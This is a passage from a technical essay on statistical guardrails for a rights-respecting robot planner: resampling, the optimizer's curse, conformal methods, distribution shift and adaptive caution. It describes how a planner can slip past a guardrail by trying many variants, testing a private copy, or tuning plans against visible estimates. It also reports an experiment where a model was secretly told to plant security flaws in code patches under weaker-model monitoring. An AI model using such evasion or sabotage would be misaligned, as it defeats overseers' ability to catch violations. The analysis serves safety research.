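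Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly, and the paper leaves experiments to future work. It suggests training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within groups with similar accuracy. Finding several would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Finding none would be weak evidence for the claim unless the groups were very large. Even if the search could recognise every dangerous Predictor, it would need about three million Predictors in each group to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million is dangerous.

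## Do the guarantees hold when the planner searches for low estimates or the world changes?

A planner can defeat an accurate guardrail simply by trying often enough. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one violating plan in 1,000. If the planner submits 1,000 variants of a plan that violates a right, and the guardrail's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one variant gets through is

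1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

The guardrail's certificate may still be correct. Suppose the calibration set contained a million everyday plans, of which 1,000 violated a right, and the guardrail approved all the harmless plans and one of the violating ones. The violation rate among approved plans would be about one in a million. But that rate was measured on everyday plans, so it doesn't apply to a set of 1,000 versions of one unlawful route past a bedroom window.

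How much a search matters depends on how many lawful plans there are to find. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies AI systems that generate many answers and submit one that an imperfect checker accepts. The same formula works for plans. Let a be the chance that a candidate is lawful and approved, and b the chance that it violates a right and is approved. If the planner draws N independent candidates and carries out a random one of those approved, the chance of a violation is

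b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N].

The table assumes that the guardrail approves every lawful plan and one violating plan in 1,000.

| Share of candidates that are lawful | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The danger is greatest for tasks the robot cannot do lawfully, which it ought to refuse. When there are many lawful plans, a long search does little harm if the planner picks at random from the approved plans. If it prefers the fastest plan, and violating plans are faster, the chance in the first row rises to 39% after 1,000 candidates.

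Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong when a model had needed two attempts, and 49% wrong when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that reviewed the same answers found at most half of these errors.

But in practice, errors are correlated. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If the guardrail treated all 1,000 variants alike, searching among them would not help the planner. However, shared errors also make extra judges less useful. Suppose a third of violating plans fool each judge 70% of the time, and the rest fool none. One judge approves 23% of violating plans, and a majority vote of three approves 26%. Requiring all three to approve a plan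 lowers the rate to 11%, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner that submits each plan only once can still exploit errors by choosing the plan with the lowest estimated risk. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option that looks best is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average.

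The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The same effect occurs in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

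For a guardrail, the curse makes the chosen plan look safer than it is. Suppose 100 plans each have a true risk of 0.01, and the module's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.0006. That plan passes a threshold of 0.001, even though its true risk is about 16 times its estimate.

If the candidate plans are independent draws from the population on which the module is calibrated, the plan with the lowest estimate still violates rights at the estimated rate. This no longer holds if the candidates are variants of one plan, or if the planner selects for reward and, among plans with equal estimates, the most rewarding ones violate rights more often.

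Smith and Winkler propose stating beforehand how much the true values probably vary and how accurate the estimates are, then correcting each estimate with Bayes' rule. If the developer believes that true risks also vary around 0.01 by a factor of three, the correction moves the estimate of 0.0006 halfway back on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.0025. The guardrail now blocks the plan, but the corrected estimate is still only a quarter of the true risk because the developer wrongly believed that the plans' risks differed.

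### Reducing the pressure on the guardrail

Bajgar and Horenovsky require that a system exert no strong optimisation pressure against its own rights protection. They argue that if rights are only obstacles to the main task, the rest of the system has an incentive to trick the module that protects them. A planner whose best plan is blocked may look for the nearest one that passes, even if it violates the right in spirit. This is one reason they want the system to optimise task reward and rights penalty together.

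Joint optimisation removes the incentive to trick the module, but the optimizer's curse remains. With a penalty of 1,000 R_max, a plan with a true risk of 0.01 is worth at most −9 R_max. If its estimated risk is 0.0006, it appears to be worth up to 0.4 R_max, so the planner carries it out even with no incentive to evade the guardrail. Basing the training penalty on actual rulings instead of estimates would correct such mistakes only if the training included enough violations to learn from.

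Limiting the number of candidates is cruder but helps in either case. With ten variants instead of 1,000, the chance that a violating plan gets through falls from 63% to 1%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that a short search can be best even when computation is free. In its programming tests, when the penalty for a wrong program that passed the checks was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

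The developer can also correct the bound for the number of variants. The chance that at least one of N variants gets through is at most N times the chance for each, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep that chance at or below 0.001, the developer needs an error rate of at most 0.001/N per variant. The last column shows how many violating plans the guardrail must block without a miss to establish that rate at 95% confidence.

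| Variants the planner may try | Permitted error rate per variant | Violating plans needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million |

If one everyday plan in 1,000 violates a right, finding three million violating plans would require labelling about three billion. The test plans must also resemble the variants, and someone has to count the variants correctly. A planner with its own copy of the module could test a million plans privately and submit only the one that passes. If it sees the estimates and not just the verdicts, it can adjust a plan step by step until the estimate is low enough. The Bayesian bound needs no correction for the number of variants because it covers every plan at once, but it holds only if the true theory is among the candidates.

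A less demanding remedy is to calibrate on plans that the planner produces. The developer lets the planner search as much as it will in use, then has the adjudicator judge only the plans that pass the guardrail. If the adjudicator finds no violation in 3,000 such plans, the violation rate among the plans the robot carries out is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, however many variants the planner tried. This result holds only for that planner, that guardrail and that amount of search.

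### When a new threshold changes the plans

Calibrating on the planner's own plans creates a feedback problem, because the planner reacts to the threshold. Suppose 10,000 plans pass a threshold of 0.001 and 50 of them lead to violations, five times the permitted rate. All 50 are among the 4,000 plans with estimates above 0.0002. The other 6,000 lead to none, so the developer lowers the threshold to 0.0002.

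The planner now reworks the 4,000 plans that no longer pass and gets 3,000 of them below the new threshold. If the changes lower the estimates but not the true risk, 1.25% of these 3,000 plans still lead to violations. That is about 38 violations among the 9,000 approved plans, a rate of 0.4% instead of zero. The zero rate came from plans made under the old threshold, so it can't be used to predict the rate once the planner adapts to the new one.

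Labelling a fresh set of plans after each change solves the problem, but every round takes as much labelling as the first and adds its own chance of a false certificate. To choose among five thresholds, the developer would have to run the planner under each and label five sets. The planner would also carry out unlawful plans during these trials, unless the adjudicator judged the plans without having them carried out.

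Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid most of these trials by limiting how far a new policy can depart from one that is already safe. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the robot, the method works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy and record which plans violate a right.
2. Train a new policy to earn more reward.
3. Cap the new policy's probability for each plan at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
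4. Estimate the capped policy's violation rate from the safe policy's records. If the capped policy chooses a plan five times as often, each record of that plan counts five times.
5. Increase β from a very small value, and stop before the estimated rate, plus a margin for the next plan, exceeds the limit α.

The table shows how the cap works for three routes, with invented figures.

| Route | Violation rate | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 5 | New policy without a cap |
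|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Edge of the courtyard | 0.001 | 9% | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle of the courtyard | 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| All routes together | | 0.0002 | 0.00095 | 0.0024 | 0.0081 |

If these rates were known exactly, a limit of 0.001 would allow β = 1 but not β = 5. But the robot has to estimate them, and the margin is calculated as if the next plan were a violation with the largest possible weight. That weight is 5 for β = 1, so the robot needs about 5,000 recorded plans even if none led to a violation, compared with 999 under ordinary conformal risk control.

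The method fits Bajgar and Horenovsky's wish that systems prefer solutions people have already used and approved. It also restricts the inventive plans that make a capable planner useful. With β = 5, the robot in the table can choose a plan at most 20 times as often as the safe policy does. If the safe policy chooses a plan once in a million trips, the robot can choose it at most once in 50,000.

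Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures the average relative change in β when one record is replaced. They assume that α is below one half, that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that both policies give nonzero probability to the same plans, and that the situations the system meets do not change. For α = 0.001, an ε of 0.01 raises the limit to about 0.011. The experiments use approximate weights because the exact ones are too hard to compute.

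In those experiments, the method kept violations near a limit of 0.2 while a program chose its own training data. In a second task, a language model designed sequences that imitate problems in biomolecular engineering. Without this control, more than 80% of its designs soon broke the constraints. Moderate limits, above 0.6, slightly improved the designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results are encouraging, but the limits are hundreds of times looser than a threshold of 0.001.

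### Known and unknown changes in the world

The world can also change independently of the planner. If the developer knows how the mix of plans will change, they can correct for it by reweighting the calibration set. In the earlier courtyard example, one crossing in ten affects people sleeping rough, and these crossings have a violation rate of 0.0055, compared with 0.0005 for the others. If the robot moves to a city where half of all crossings affect people sleeping rough, each record of such a crossing gets a weight of 5 and every other record a weight of 0.56. This raises the average violation rate from 0.001 to 0.003, the correct rate for the new city.

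The developer can estimate these weights from unlabelled plans in the new city, without asking the adjudicator. But Gupta and colleagues show that, with reweighting, their bound on the calibration error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Here that ratio is 9, so the bound becomes 81 times looser, and restoring it would take 6,561 times as many labelled plans. The bound is cautious, and the real increase in error may be much smaller. Gupta and colleagues call the problem hopeless if the weights are unknown and can take any form.

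Reweighting also assumes that plans with the same description keep the same risk. A ruling that courtyards belong to the home would change the risk of every crossing, even if the mix of crossings stayed the same.

For unknown changes, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much protection a conformal method can lose. They assign each calibration case a weight before seeing the data, usually giving recent cases more. Applied to a guardrail, and assuming independent plans, their result is

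P(approved and a violation) ≤ α + 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ.

Here wᵢ is calibration plan i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution it came from and today's. Old plans can therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly if their weights are small.

For rare violations, however, the guardrail must use many past plans. Suppose the weights shrink gradually with age, so that the guardrail effectively uses 2,000 plans. The new plan's own share of the weight is then 1/2,000, and the guardrail cannot approve anything unless α is at least 0.0005. To keep the total limit at 0.001, the loss from change must also be at most 0.0005, so the distribution can shift by no more than about one part in eight million from one plan to the next. For a single robot with 10,000 labelled plans a year, that is a total variation of only about 0.001 per year. With a fleet of 1,000 robots,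 the distribution could shift 1,000 times faster, if somebody labelled all ten million plans each year.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. If a court ruling changes the law, the same guardrail needs about 15,000 labelled plans from after the ruling before the bound on its loss falls to 0.0005. Barber and colleagues warn that an additive loss can be substantial when the target is extremely low.

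Weighting does help with ordinary targets. On Australian electricity data that drifted over two and a half years, the standard method missed the true value 14.8% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The weighted versions missed it about 11% of the time.

A developer can rarely calculate the loss in advance, though. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds from a different distance, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound allows a loss of up to 2, which is useless because coverage can't fall by more than 1, while the new bound still makes 90% coverage possible.

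### Guarantees for any sequence of events

Some guarantees assume nothing about where plans and outcomes come from. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no events, even one chosen by an opponent. The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who knew every forecast in advance could keep the forecaster from becoming calibrated by making the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and preventing it otherwise.

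The theorem does not protect a guardrail from a planner that sees the estimate before choosing a plan, because that planner is in the opponent's position. The forecaster also needs to know only the past outcomes of the events, so it may be no better at telling dangerous plans from harmless ones than a system that always reports the base rate.

Other methods adjust the level of caution instead of the forecasts. Barber and colleagues describe adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It compares the success rate so far with the target and makes the next prediction more or less cautious accordingly. Conformal decision theory extends this idea to actions. Let λ be the system's level of caution, η the size of each adjustment and α the permitted violation rate. After each plan,

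new λ = λ + η(V − α),

where V is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.001, each violation raises λ by 0.999η and each harmless plan lowers it by 0.001η, so 999 harmless plans cancel out one violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up these adjustments. After T plans, λ has changed by η times the difference between the number of violations and αT. Suppose that above some level λ* the system always chooses a fallback that never violates a right. Violations then stop at that level, so λ cannot rise more than one step above it. If λ starts at λ₀, this gives

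violations ≤ αT + (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1.

For example, with α = 0.001, λ* = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, at most 21 of 10,000 plans can violate a right. Starting at λ₀ = λ* instead reduces the limit to 11. The limit holds even if the law changes or the planner searches for the guardrail's errors, as long as the fallback remains safe and the system learns of each violation immediately.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this rule to let weaker AI models supervise a stronger one. Each weaker model scores every possible action. The penalty for an action is λ times the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness after the penalty.

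In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate patches for each of 300 real software problems. In half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw into the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches without knowing what flaws to expect. The fallback was the patch that had taken the least work.

| Permitted rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
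|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates are close to the permitted ones, although the 1.3% rate is based on only four flawed patches. In a text-based game with ethical choices, violation rates were 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7% for targets of 5, 10 and 15%, compared with 21.5% without oversight.

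For rights, that accuracy is a drawback, because the rule holds a long-run average by reacting to violations that have already happened. Greater caution afterwards does not help the person whose right the robot violated. The rule also responds to harmless plans by lowering λ, which makes the system less cautious. Even if the robot could do its work without violating any rights, the rule would keep lowering λ, possibly until the robot violated one. If α is one in a million, a robot that makes 10,000 plans a year and violates rights at exactly the permitted rate would be corrected about once a century. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

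Slow or missing complaints weaken the guarantee further. Overman and Bayati show that if the system learns of each outcome at most D plans later, the limit on violations rises by D. If a ruling takes three years and the robot carries out 10,000 plans a year, D is 30,000, so the limit would permit a violation on every plan in those three years. Missing complaints don't cancel out over time as random reporting errors largely do, because the rule controls only the rate of recorded violations.

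The rule would be easier to defend if it learned from plans that had not been carried out. The adjudicator could review a random sample of approved plans before the robot acted, and each ruling would adjust λ. Nobody would then have to suffer a violation for the rule to learn from it. But with a true violation rate of 0.001, the adjudicator would have to review about 1,000 plans to find each violation, and could judge only the consequences that the system had predicted.
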